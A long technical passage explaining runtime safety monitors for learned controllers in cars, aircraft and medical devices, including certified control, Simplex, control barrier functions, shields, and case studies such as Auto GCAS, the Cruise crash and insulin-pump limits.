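The argument is an engineering judgement rather than a proof, and its strength depends on the sensor. A sensor unaffected by snow would remove this particular conflict. The argument is stronger for cameras, because even a basic task such as finding a pedestrian generally needs a neural net.

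### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Factoring a large number is slow, for example, but anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them. In certified control, the main system has to find evidence that its proposed action is safe, and the monitor only checks the evidence. For a car that proposes to continue in its lane, it works as follows:

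1. The LiDAR unit adds a cryptographic signature to its readings, so that the main system cannot alter or invent them.
2. The main system removes the snow with whatever software it likes and selects readings that show a clear path.
3. It puts the proposed action and the selected readings into a *certificate*, along with any interpretation the monitor needs, such as the edges of the lane.
4. The monitor verifies the signatures. It then checks that every point is at least the car's stopping distance away, that the points extend across the whole width and height of the lane, and that no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set maximum.
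5. If the certificate passes, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise it blocks the action or substitutes a safer one, such as braking.

The limit on gaps prevents the main system from hiding an obstacle by leaving out readings. Each LiDAR point is physical evidence that nothing blocks the line between the sensor and that point. If the main system mistakes a fallen branch for snow and discards the branch's points, it leaves a hole in the coverage and the monitor rejects the certificate. Discarding the points from real snowflakes leaves smaller, scattered holes, and enough beams pass between the flakes to cover the lane unless the snow is very heavy.

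The proof begins with a single row of points at horizontal positions $x_1, \dots, x_n$. If neighbouring points satisfy

$$|x_{i+1} - x_i| \le \delta,$$

then any object in the lane wider than $\delta$ must overlap at least one of them. The beam towards that point would have struck the object, and the LiDAR would have recorded a distance shorter than the stopping distance. The monitor would then have refused the certificate. Jackson and colleagues checked this step with the theorem prover Z3 for rows of up to 100 points, and proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out the checks.

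The extension to height contains a small error. It sets the minimum height of a detectable object at the maximum spacing between rows plus the maximum deviation of a point from its row. The deviation should count twice, because the points in one row may all be too high while those in the next are all too low. With rows 10 cm apart and a permitted deviation of 2 cm, the gap can reach 14 cm, so a 13 cm object could go undetected despite the stated limit of 12 cm. The error is easy to correct, but the safety claim depends on the argument connecting the checks to the road as well as on the code, and the mechanical proof covered only the one-dimensional step.

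Jackson and colleagues tried the method on a one-tenth-scale race car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted the controller's certificates when confetti fell in front of the car and the way ahead was otherwise clear. When the researchers altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out the cables, the monitor rejected its certificates. These demonstrations do not give a rate of missed obstacles or false alarms.

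The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller functions that produced the certificate. This ratio of almost 70 to one is mostly due to two general-purpose libraries, which account for 2,064 of the controller's lines. Engineers have verified larger programs, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, with about 10,000 lines, although its proof took 25 to 30 person-years. Having less code to verify would matter far more in a production car, where the software that interprets the scene includes neural networks that may be impossible to verify.

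### What certified control still trusts

The sensors, the actuators and the low-level controller that carries out commands remain in the trusted base. A signature proves that a reading came from the LiDAR unit, but the unit may still have measured incorrectly. The race car's LiDAR did not yet sign its readings, but timing tests indicated that a simple scheme could sign and verify 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds.

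The LiDAR certificate also depends on the main system having located the lane correctly. Otherwise, the monitor may confirm that the wrong strip of road is clear. Jackson and colleagues designed a second certificate to check the lane, containing a signed and timestamped camera image with the proposed lane lines. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and consistent with markings in the image. It rejects images more than 0.8 seconds old and orders a stop if no valid certificate arrives within that time. In recordings from openpilot, a driver-assistance program, the monitor caught several errors in lane detection. It also rejected lanes because the paint had faded or other cars hid the markings.

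The LiDAR check can miss some dangerous objects, such as a tall pole thinner than the permitted gap, and it can stop the car for a harmless paper bag just as it would for a rock. A fault in the main system can also invalidate a certificate and make the car brake on a clear road. A network that maps camera images directly to steering commands doesn't produce evidence as a by-product, so engineers would have to build separate software to assemble it.

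### Cross-checking the perception system

A car can instead use two perception systems with different sensors or algorithms and compare their results. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues object that this needs much more computing power and that the weaker system often determines how the car behaves. For instance, if it reports phantom obstacles, the car keeps braking. At Intel, they developed a check that needs less computing power and looks only for errors large enough to matter.

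Their monitor divides the area around the car into square cells and uses LiDAR to estimate which cells contain an obstacle. It then compares this *occupancy grid* with the perception system's list of objects. An occupied cell with no listed object suggests a missed object, and a listed object in empty cells suggests a false detection. A separate check looks for impossible motion, such as a pedestrian whose position jumps several metres between two measurements.

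Buerkle and colleagues tested the monitor in a driving simulator by adding errors to a correct list of objects. With cells half a metre wide, it detected over 90% of position errors larger than 0.7 metres and gave no false alarms until position noise exceeded about 0.3 metres. On real LiDAR recordings, detection levelled off at around 90% because some objects were hidden from the sensor behind others.

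The monitor was much worse at detecting speed errors. It detected brief ones above 2 m/s but reliably detected persistent ones only above 6 m/s, although Buerkle and colleagues consider an error of about 3 m/s potentially critical. In the following-distance example, overestimating the front car's speed by 6 m/s reduces the required gap from 40.4 to 23.1 metres. The occupancy grid cannot help detect speed errors because it contains only positions.

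Unlike certified control, this check needs only a list of objects from the main system. But the monitor has to interpret the LiDAR data itself, so heavy snow would probably cause the same difficulty that Jackson and colleagues describe. The check ran quickly on a low-power processor and is useful as an extra layer, but its results do not justify removing the main perception system from the trusted base.

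### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors check for signs that the perception model may be wrong, without computing the correct output. Many test whether an input is *out of distribution*, meaning it differs substantially from the training data. For example, a model trained on street scenes with no category for dogs cannot correctly label a dog that runs into the road.

An image's unfamiliarity is a poor guide to whether a model will get it wrong, because the model may handle an unusual image well and fail on an ordinary one. Ferreira and colleagues also found conflicting evidence about which detectors work, and cite a comparison in which several methods performed poorly despite good results in their original papers.

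Part of the confusion came from researchers measuring success in different ways. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that apply to any such monitor. Let $S$ be a score for the safety of what follows a prediction, and $M$ a score for progress with the task. The subscript $f$ means the model alone, $f,m$ the model with its monitor, and $*$ a model that is always right. Averaged over the operational design domain, the measures are:

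$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Safety Gain} &= \mathbb{E}[S_{f,m} - S_f],\\
\text{Residual Hazard} &= \mathbb{E}[S_* - S_{f,m}],\\
\text{Availability Cost} &= \mathbb{E}[M_f - M_{f,m}].
\end{aligned}$$

Safety Gain is the hazard the monitor removes, Residual Hazard is what remains, and Availability Cost is the useful work lost. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor. Safety Gain is negative if false alarms cause more harm than the monitor prevents.

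Researchers often count each prediction as right or wrong. Safety Gain is then the share of all inputs on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects its prediction, and Residual Hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its prediction. Availability Cost is the share on which the model is right but the monitor rejects its prediction. Coverage is Safety Gain divided by the sum of Safety Gain and Residual Hazard. Guerin and colleagues stress that the results apply only to the model and domain tested.

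### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used these measures to test three kinds of monitor together. The task was to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft, using a small neural network trained on 6,410 synthetic images. The monitors worked in sequence:

- The *operating-domain monitor* checked whether the aircraft's position and orientation were within the defined approach path. It assumed accurate data from other sensors, such as satellite navigation.
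- The *unfamiliar-input monitor* measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejected values that were extreme compared with the training images.
- The *model-error monitor* compared values inside the network with those it had produced during correct detections.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or drew its outline too inaccurately. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, gives the error rate among the images that each monitor let through.

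| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Model error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught about 48% of the errors. Their gains were nearly additive, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement each other. But the monitors also rejected images that the network had handled correctly, amounting to 31% of all images. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three monitors, only slightly less often than with no monitor. The combination achieved a Safety Gain of 0.097, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have given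 about 0.082.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the operating-domain monitor, which is meant to reject approaches outside the approved path even if the network finds the runway. The model-error monitor offered the best trade-off, catching about as many errors as either of the others while rejecting fewer than half as many good images.

Dario and colleagues then degraded the images with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. With mild noise, the unfamiliar-input monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8% of the images. With moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught fewer than a sixth of the errors. The model-error monitor did poorly on most of the degraded images, probably because it depends on the same network that the degradation disrupts (a common-cause failure).

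Dario and colleagues conclude that so many rejections make the current monitors unfit for safety-critical systems. They deliberately used simple monitors and evaluated each image separately, whereas a landing aircraft receives a continuous sequence. Combining successive images might reduce isolated errors, but it would not help if the network made errors on the same runway throughout the approach.

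### Missing and outdated facts about a patient

A clinical checker usually relies on records, which may be old or incomplete. The example methotrexate rules require a kidney test from the past three months. A value of 85 could be from last month or last year, so the checker needs the date too. It should treat an old or missing result as a reason to refer the patient, not as a pass.

Software that retrieves the data can cause the same problem even when the record is complete. *EHR-MCP* (2025) tested a language model that retrieved hospital data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to software tools. The model always called an appropriate tool, but it sometimes requested the wrong date range. Some requests covered so long a period that they exceeded the record limit, while others covered only the day of the intervention and missed relevant results. For one patient,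 the laboratory-data task gave wrong results in five of ten runs.

A checker can avoid some of these errors by running its own fixed query instead of relying on the model's summary. Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar variation on certified control, in which the certificate specifies where to look and the monitor obtains the readings itself. In a hospital, the model could cite a laboratory result, and the checker would retrieve it and verify the patient, date and units.

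The approach works less well for proving that something is absent. Unlike a missing LiDAR point, which leaves a visible gap, a missing prescription leaves no trace in a list of drugs. If another clinic prescribed trimethoprim and the hospital never received that clinic's records, an order for methotrexate will pass the rule against combining the two drugs. The system may have to ask the patient about other prescriptions, though patients can forget them too.

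### Artefacts in glucose monitors

Automated insulin pumps depend on continuous glucose monitors, which measure glucose in the fluid under the skin. That value lags behind blood glucose by several minutes. Lying on the sensor can produce a falsely low reading, and paracetamol raises the readings of some models. A falsely low reading usually makes the pump withhold insulin, which lets glucose rise gradually, while a falsely high one can make it deliver insulin the patient doesn't need.

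Suppose a patient's true glucose is 110 mg/dL, which is the pump's target, but the sensor reads 180. If one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the pump calculates a correction of 1.4 units. That dose would lower the true level to about 40 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. A rule limiting each correction to two units would allow the dose, as would a rule against giving insulin when the reading is low.

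Limits on how fast glucose can plausibly change may catch a sudden artefact, such as the drop when a patient rolls onto the sensor, but they are less useful against a slow, steady error. A finger-prick blood test provides a separate measurement, but the patient has to be awake to do it. A limit on total insulin over several hours doesn't depend on the current reading, so it can reduce the damage from an undetected error, much as the new limits on MCAS do.

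### The right data for the wrong patient

A record can be recent and accurate but belong to the wrong patient. Klang and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Agents Don’t Care*, tested whether language models would detect this. The models had to copy diagnosis codes from the headers of emergency department visits into patient records, and they could enter "UNKNOWN" if uncertain. Each batch contained ten visits by one patient. In the altered batches, one visit had another patient's entire header, a medical record number with one wrong digit, or a different age.

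Six models made 1.2 million tool calls in the experiment, and they usually copied the codes despite the mismatch. GPT-4.1 flagged 17.4% of the swapped headers and never detected the subtler changes. GPT-4.1-nano detected 4.4% of the swapped headers and under 1% of the changed record numbers or ages. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it gave no response in 12.6% of cases.

These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. The task also tested whether the models would notice a problem while copying codes, which is harder than answering a direct question about identity. But a hospital doesn't need a language model for this check, because a few lines of ordinary code can compare record numbers, catch a wrong digit every time, and check the age against the date of birth. Klang and colleagues also call for explicit identity verification before deployment.

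False information in the right patient's notes is harder to catch, because checking that the record number matches won't reveal it. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that nine leading language models, tested with more than a million prompts, could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes.

Checking that the numbers match also fails to catch the mistake when someone opens the wrong chart at the start, because everything in that chart is consistent. Detecting the mistake requires information from outside the record. A nurse can scan the patient's wristband, but an online prescription service has to ask patients who they are and compare the answers with the chart.

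## Enforcing the rules on physical actions

A checker with a good rule and accurate data can still act too late. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not yet broken the rule "do not hit the wall", but no command can prevent the crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to explain why a checker needs a stricter test than the rule. The test is whether the system is in the *safe set*, which contains only the states from which the available controls can keep it within the rule indefinitely. For the car, these are the states in which it can still stop before the wall.

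Engineers have three main ways of keeping a machine inside its safe set. The Simplex architecture hands control to a backup controller, a control barrier function adjusts the command, and a shield removes dangerous options from the model's choices. All three come with proofs that depend on conditions a real road or patient may not meet.

### Switching to a backup controller

Lui Sha set out the principle behind Simplex in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

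Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove that a faster one is. They can run the fast program, check that its output is in order, and use the slow program if the check fails or time runs out. As long as the fast program can only rearrange the items, the final list is always correct.

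A driving command has no equivalent of "the list is in order", so Sha proposes checking where the command would lead. If the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state, the system gives the command the benefit of the doubt. Let $x$ now stand for the state of the machine, $p$ for the command the learned model proposes, $F(x,p)$ for the predicted next state, $S$ for the safe set and $b(x)$ for the backup controller's command. The machine then carries out

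$$u = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } F(x,p) \in S,\\ b(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The proof is a short induction. If the machine is in $S$ and the proposal passes, the next state is in $S$ by the test. If the proposal fails, the next state is in $S$ because engineers chose $S$ so that the backup controller never leaves it. The argument assumes that:

- the machine starts inside $S$;
- the backup controller really does stay inside $S$, using only forces the actuators can deliver;
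- the measured state and the prediction $F$ are accurate, or $S$ includes a margin for their errors;
- the check and the switch finish in time.

The proof assumes nothing about the learned model, so developers can retrain or replace the model without redoing it. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The complex controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

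Engineers can calculate $S$ in advance for a simple machine, but the calculation becomes intractable as the number of variables grows. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the system simulates the backup manoeuvre during operation, starting from the predicted next state. The proposal passes if the simulated manoeuvre breaks no rule and ends in a known safe state, such as a standstill. This needs more computing power on board, and the simulation becomes less accurate the longer the manoeuvre lasts.

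Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built a small physical version. A neural network balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm, and a conventional controller takes over when the state leaves the region

$$x^{\mathsf T} P x < 1.$$

Here $x$ holds the two angles and their rates of change, and the matrix $P$ describes an ellipsoid of states from which the conventional controller can recover. The network regains control only when the value falls below 0.1, which stops the two controllers from alternating rapidly. The switch worked when the researchers pushed the pendulum.

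However, their monitor tests the current state rather than the predicted next one, so a single bad command could in principle carry the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a point beyond recovery. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this and report that it never happened in extensive experiments, probably because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region. That is good enough for a laboratory pendulum, but it means the safety claim rests on successful trials rather than a proof.

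### A valid proof and a collision at 8 m/s

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, and its brakes respond after 0.1 seconds and then slow it at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$20 \times 0.1 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} = 2 + 33.3 = 35.3 \text{ metres}.$$

A Simplex checker that brakes before the gap to a stationary obstacle falls below 35.3 metres will always stop the car in time. Now suppose the perception system first reports the obstacle at 30 metres, because the car has just come over the crest of a hill. The checker brakes at once. The car covers 2 metres before the brakes respond and has 28 metres left in which to slow down, so it hits the obstacle at

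$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 28} = 8 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 29 km/h. The proof is still valid. It covers cars that start inside the safe set, and this car was already outside it when the obstacle appeared in the data.

The remedy is to treat the limit of what the sensors can see as an obstacle. With 30 metres of visible road, the highest permissible speed $v$ satisfies $0.1v + v^2/12 = 30$, which gives 18.4 m/s. Driving 1.6 m/s slower would have prevented the collision. Certified control already does this, because its monitor requires evidence that the road is clear for the whole stopping distance. Neither method protects against a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van onto road that was clear a moment before. To handle that case, the designers must also make assumptions about how people move.

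### Dropping the verified backup

Proving that a backup controller is safe can be difficult in itself, especially for machines with complicated dynamics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for such a proof by checking individual plans. In a car, their method would work as follows:

1. The learned model proposes the next command.
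2. An unverified planner extends it into a complete sequence, such as that command followed by braking to a standstill.
3. A decision module simulates the sequence. If the car stays safe throughout and can remain safe afterwards, the module stores the sequence in place of the old one.
4. The car carries out the first command of whichever sequence is in storage.

If the planner produces a dangerous plan, or none at all, the car follows the rest of the last plan that passed the check. The safety theorem holds even if the learned model and the planner are both wrong at any time, as long as the car starts with a safe plan and the decision module accepts only permanently safe plans.

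That theorem would still hold if the module rejected every new plan, but the car could not complete its trip. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove separately that the learned model keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a way to recover, the planner finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. In one simulation, neural networks steered a group of F-16s across a circle, and two of the aircraft collided. With the checks in place, 15 aircraft crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern resembling a roundabout.

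The method requires proof that the decision module and its model of the world are correct, instead of proof that the backup is. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider this excessive, since conventional control theory also needs an accurate model. Their position is reasonable for aircraft motion but harder to accept for a city street, where a stored plan is safe only if everyone else behaves within the range the simulation allowed for.

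### Changing the command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the whole command, which can mean full braking in response to a small excess of speed. Such interventions are unpleasant for passengers and wear out the machinery. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler correction. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) develops the method with cars as the intended application, and *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys the theory.

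The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Every command $u$ must then satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. A common choice is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ for some positive constant $\gamma$. The safety function may then fall quickly when the machine is far from danger, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it. It always stays above $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, where $h(0)$ is its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

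Many machines obey equations of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, in which the command enters linearly. The filter can then find the closest permissible command to the proposal $p$ by solving

$$\begin{aligned} u^* = \arg\min_u\;& \tfrac12\lVert u-p\rVert^2\\ \text{subject to}\;& \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)). \end{aligned}$$

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can solve many times a second.

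For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, let $D$ be the gap, $v$ the speed and $u$ the acceleration. If the car can brake at 6 m/s² and the small delay is ignored, a suitable function is the gap minus the braking distance, $h = D - v^2/12$. The inequality then reduces to an upper limit on acceleration:

$$u \le 6\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ per second and the car at 20 m/s, the limits are:

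| Gap (m) | Safety function $h$ (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.7 | 4.0 |
| 73.3 | 40.0 | 0 |
| 60 | 26.7 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 11.7 | −4.25 |
| 33.3 | 0 | −6.0 |

When the gap is 60 metres, the filter overrides the learned model's proposal to accelerate at 1 m/s² and makes the car brake at 2 m/s², but it leaves a proposal to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged. Simplex would do nothing until the gap was little more than 33 metres and would then brake as hard as it could. The constant $\gamma$ determines how early the filter acts. With $\gamma = 2$, it would not require braking until the gap fell to 43.3 metres.

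The safety theorem in the survey assumes that the equations of motion are right, that the car starts in the safe set, and that some available command satisfies the inequality in every state. It also assumes that $h$ is smooth, that its gradient is nonzero on the boundary, and that the controller's commands do not jump as the state changes. Since the theorem treats time as continuous, a computer that updates its commands at intervals needs extra margin.

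A poor choice of $h$ can make the filter useless. If the designer uses only the gap, $h = D$, then $\dot h = -v$, which does not depend on the current acceleration. The inequality therefore contains no $u$, and the filter has nothing to adjust. Including the braking distance in $h$ solves this problem and also guarantees that full braking always satisfies the rule, provided the car can brake at 6 m/s². On a wet road where the tyres allow only 4 m/s², the filter would already require harder braking than the car can deliver at a gap of 45 metres.

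The quadratic program then has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for ruling this out in advance, but only for machines with linear equations of motion. Ames, Coogan and colleagues also point out that enforcing the inequality brings a machine back towards the safe set if noise or modelling errors force it out. This helps a slow robot that drifts across a keep-out line, but not a car that has passed the last point where it could brake in time, because no available command satisfies the inequality.

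A safety filter can also prevent a system from reaching its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies controllers that would always reach their goal without a filter, and finds that with one they may stop in the wrong place, circle forever or drift arbitrarily far away. For example, if a robot's goal is directly behind a pillar, the controller keeps commanding it forward and the filter keeps blocking the movement, so the robot stays in front of the pillar unless a planner routes it around.

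### Shielding a reinforcement learner

A reinforcement learner discovers by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so it may have to cause an accident before it learns to avoid one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) prevent this with a *shield*, which enforces the rules during and after training. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the learner's choice if it is unsafe.

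One example is a tank that holds up to 100 litres of hot water. The learner opens and closes the inlet valve with the goal of saving energy, but the tank must never overflow or run dry. After each change, the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Water flows in at one to two litres a second when the valve is open, and flows out at up to one litre a second.

The shield has to account for what could happen before the valve can be switched again. Opening the valve commits the system to three seconds of inflow, which could add six litres if nobody draws any water, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. Closing the valve could drain three litres from the tank before it can open again, so the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least four litres.

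Alshiekh and colleagues use an algorithm instead of working out such thresholds by hand. They write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen, and combine them with a simplified model of the tank. This produces a game with 602 states in which the environment can make any move the model permits. The algorithm finds every state from which the controller can avoid breaking the rules, whatever moves the environment makes. The shield then allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

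They prove that a shield of this kind enforces the rules, always leaves at least one action available, and blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. The proof assumes that the simplified model includes everything the real environment can do. If the inflow reached three litres a second, the model would be wrong and the guarantee would no longer hold. A cruder model can cover more possibilities, but then the shield blocks more harmless actions.

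A shield that replaces unsafe actions must usually stay in place after training. In one version, the learner credits its own unsafe choice with the reward for the replacement action, so it may never learn to avoid that choice. Removing the shield because the trained system had a clean record would be a serious mistake, since that record may depend on the shield.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

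The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the Simplex idea to a human pilot. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The F-16 version always uses this manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots recognise from their training.

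The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in late 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By the summer of 2019, Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, counted eight pilots and seven aircraft saved. That count has no comparison group, but an aircraft in a steep dive with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed without the system.

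Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, and when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the whole system off.

This order makes sense because a false alarm may lead pilots to switch the system off and lose all its protection. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last possible moment to pull up, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

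### Choosing a fallback

The fallback for Auto GCAS is easy to choose, since levelling the wings and climbing is nearly always better than continuing towards the ground. For other machines, the right fallback depends on where they can safely remain. A car or a small drone can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps clear of its neighbours without using fuel.

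The Cruise crash in San Francisco shows that pulling over after a collision, a reasonable fallback, can cause injury. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the taxi could not stop in time and hit her. It halted after the impact, but then drove about 20 feet to pull over, dragging the woman trapped underneath.

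*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), an analysis based on the investigation that Cruise commissioned, traces the dragging to a manoeuvre meant to improve safety. The car had not detected the pedestrian beneath it and was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for something like a safe state. Leaving a traffic lane after a minor collision is normally sensible, because a stationary car may cause another crash.

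Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In recall documents published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said that a collision detection subsystem selected whether the car pulled over or stayed put, based on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The subsystem could make the wrong selection after the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. NHTSA (2023) warned that further movement could increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

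Pulling over was a backup manoeuvre that, in the terms of the Simplex proof, did not keep the system safe from the state in which it began. Cruise's designers had a suitable alternative, since the car could have stayed where it was, but choosing between the two relied on perception when it was least reliable. A safer rule would keep the car stationary after any impact until there was positive confirmation that nobody was underneath. The drawback is that more damaged cars would be left standing in traffic, but this is usually less harmful than dragging a person.

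### When withholding treatment is dangerous

Sha discusses a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery by pressing a button. The drugs can kill, so the pump must be able to withhold a dose whatever the patient does. Withholding a painkiller may leave the patient in pain but is unlikely to be fatal. However, withholding insulin for long enough can also be fatal.

Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause a seizure or loss of consciousness. Too little is also dangerous for people with type 1 diabetes, who make almost no insulin of their own. Without enough insulin, their bodies break down fat and produce acids called ketones, which can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a condition that is fatal if untreated. Neither giving insulin nor stopping it is therefore a safe state. A short suspension is a good response to low glucose, but it needs a time limit.

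Control-IQ, the software in an insulin pump made by Tandem Diabetes Care, has graduated limits. It predicts the patient's glucose 30 minutes ahead and, in its standard mode, responds as follows:

| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stop basal insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduce the basal rate |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keep the programmed rate |
| Above 160 | Increase the basal rate |
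| Above 180 | Also give a correction dose if needed, at most once an hour |

The pump automatically delivers only 60% of the correction dose it calculates, which gives some protection against a bad sensor. In the earlier example, where the sensor falsely read 180, the full dose would have lowered the patient's true glucose to about 40. Sixty per cent of that dose would have left it at about 68, which is slightly low but much less dangerous.

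These pumps mostly use conventional algorithms, not learned ones, but the same limits could constrain a learned dosing model. The best evidence for a suspension rule comes from a trial that tested little besides that rule. In *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (2013), Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues gave 247 people with type 1 diabetes a pump and a glucose sensor for three months. For about half, the pump also stopped insulin for up to two hours when glucose fell to a set threshold, then resumed the basal rate even if nobody had responded.

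People with the suspension feature had 1.5 nighttime episodes of low glucose per week, compared with 2.2 for people without it. Four people had severe episodes, all in the group without the feature. Average glucose changed by about the same amount in both groups, and nobody developed ketoacidosis. The numbers are too small to support strong conclusions about rare harms. But the two groups differed only in the safety rule, so the results are unusually direct evidence that such a layer reduces harm.

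*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) compared the whole Control-IQ system with a pump and sensor without automatic control in 168 participants. The time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% of the day in the Control-IQ group and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. Time below 70 mg/dL also fell slightly in the Control-IQ group. The one case of ketoacidosis was in the Control-IQ group, after the tubing that delivers insulin failed. The trusted base therefore includes the tubing, because a limit on the commanded dose cannot help when the insulin does not reach the body.

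### A classical driving program beside a learned one

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV, the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, uses a complete conventional driving program as the fallback for the learned Alpamayo model. NVIDIA calls this a "dual-stack architecture" and describes the conventional stack as safety-certified. Emergency braking and evasive steering provide further protection.

This resembles Simplex. Unlike a fallback that only brakes, the classical program can keep driving if the evaluator rejects the learned model's plan, so the car need not stop in a fast lane. However, a program that drives through a city is far harder to verify than a braking routine. Certification shows that engineers followed a demanding process and met defined requirements, but the Simplex theorem holds only if the classical program can recover from every state in which it might take over.

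NVIDIA's product description does not give the switching rule or define those states, so there is no public basis for applying the theorem to DRIVE AV. The arrangement may still reduce accidents considerably, because a second stack with its own perception can catch mistakes that only the learned model makes. Fog or a dirty camera could affect both stacks.

### Why separate protection for each part is not enough

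Giving each of a large system's many controllers its own Simplex switch can fail, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) shows with a small rover. The rover's mission planner chooses its destinations, and another component steers. The rover must never run out of power, so when the battery gets low, the mission planner's backup sends it back to the last charging station.

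Suppose the rover left the station with 100 units of energy and has used 48. The planner's backup turns it around with 52 units left, which is enough if the return trip uses no more energy than the outward one. But the steering component's advanced controller is still steering, and it has found an interesting route that uses 60. The route hits no obstacles, so the steering component's safety switch doesn't trigger. Both components follow their own rules, but the rover runs out of energy when it still needs eight more units to reach the charger.

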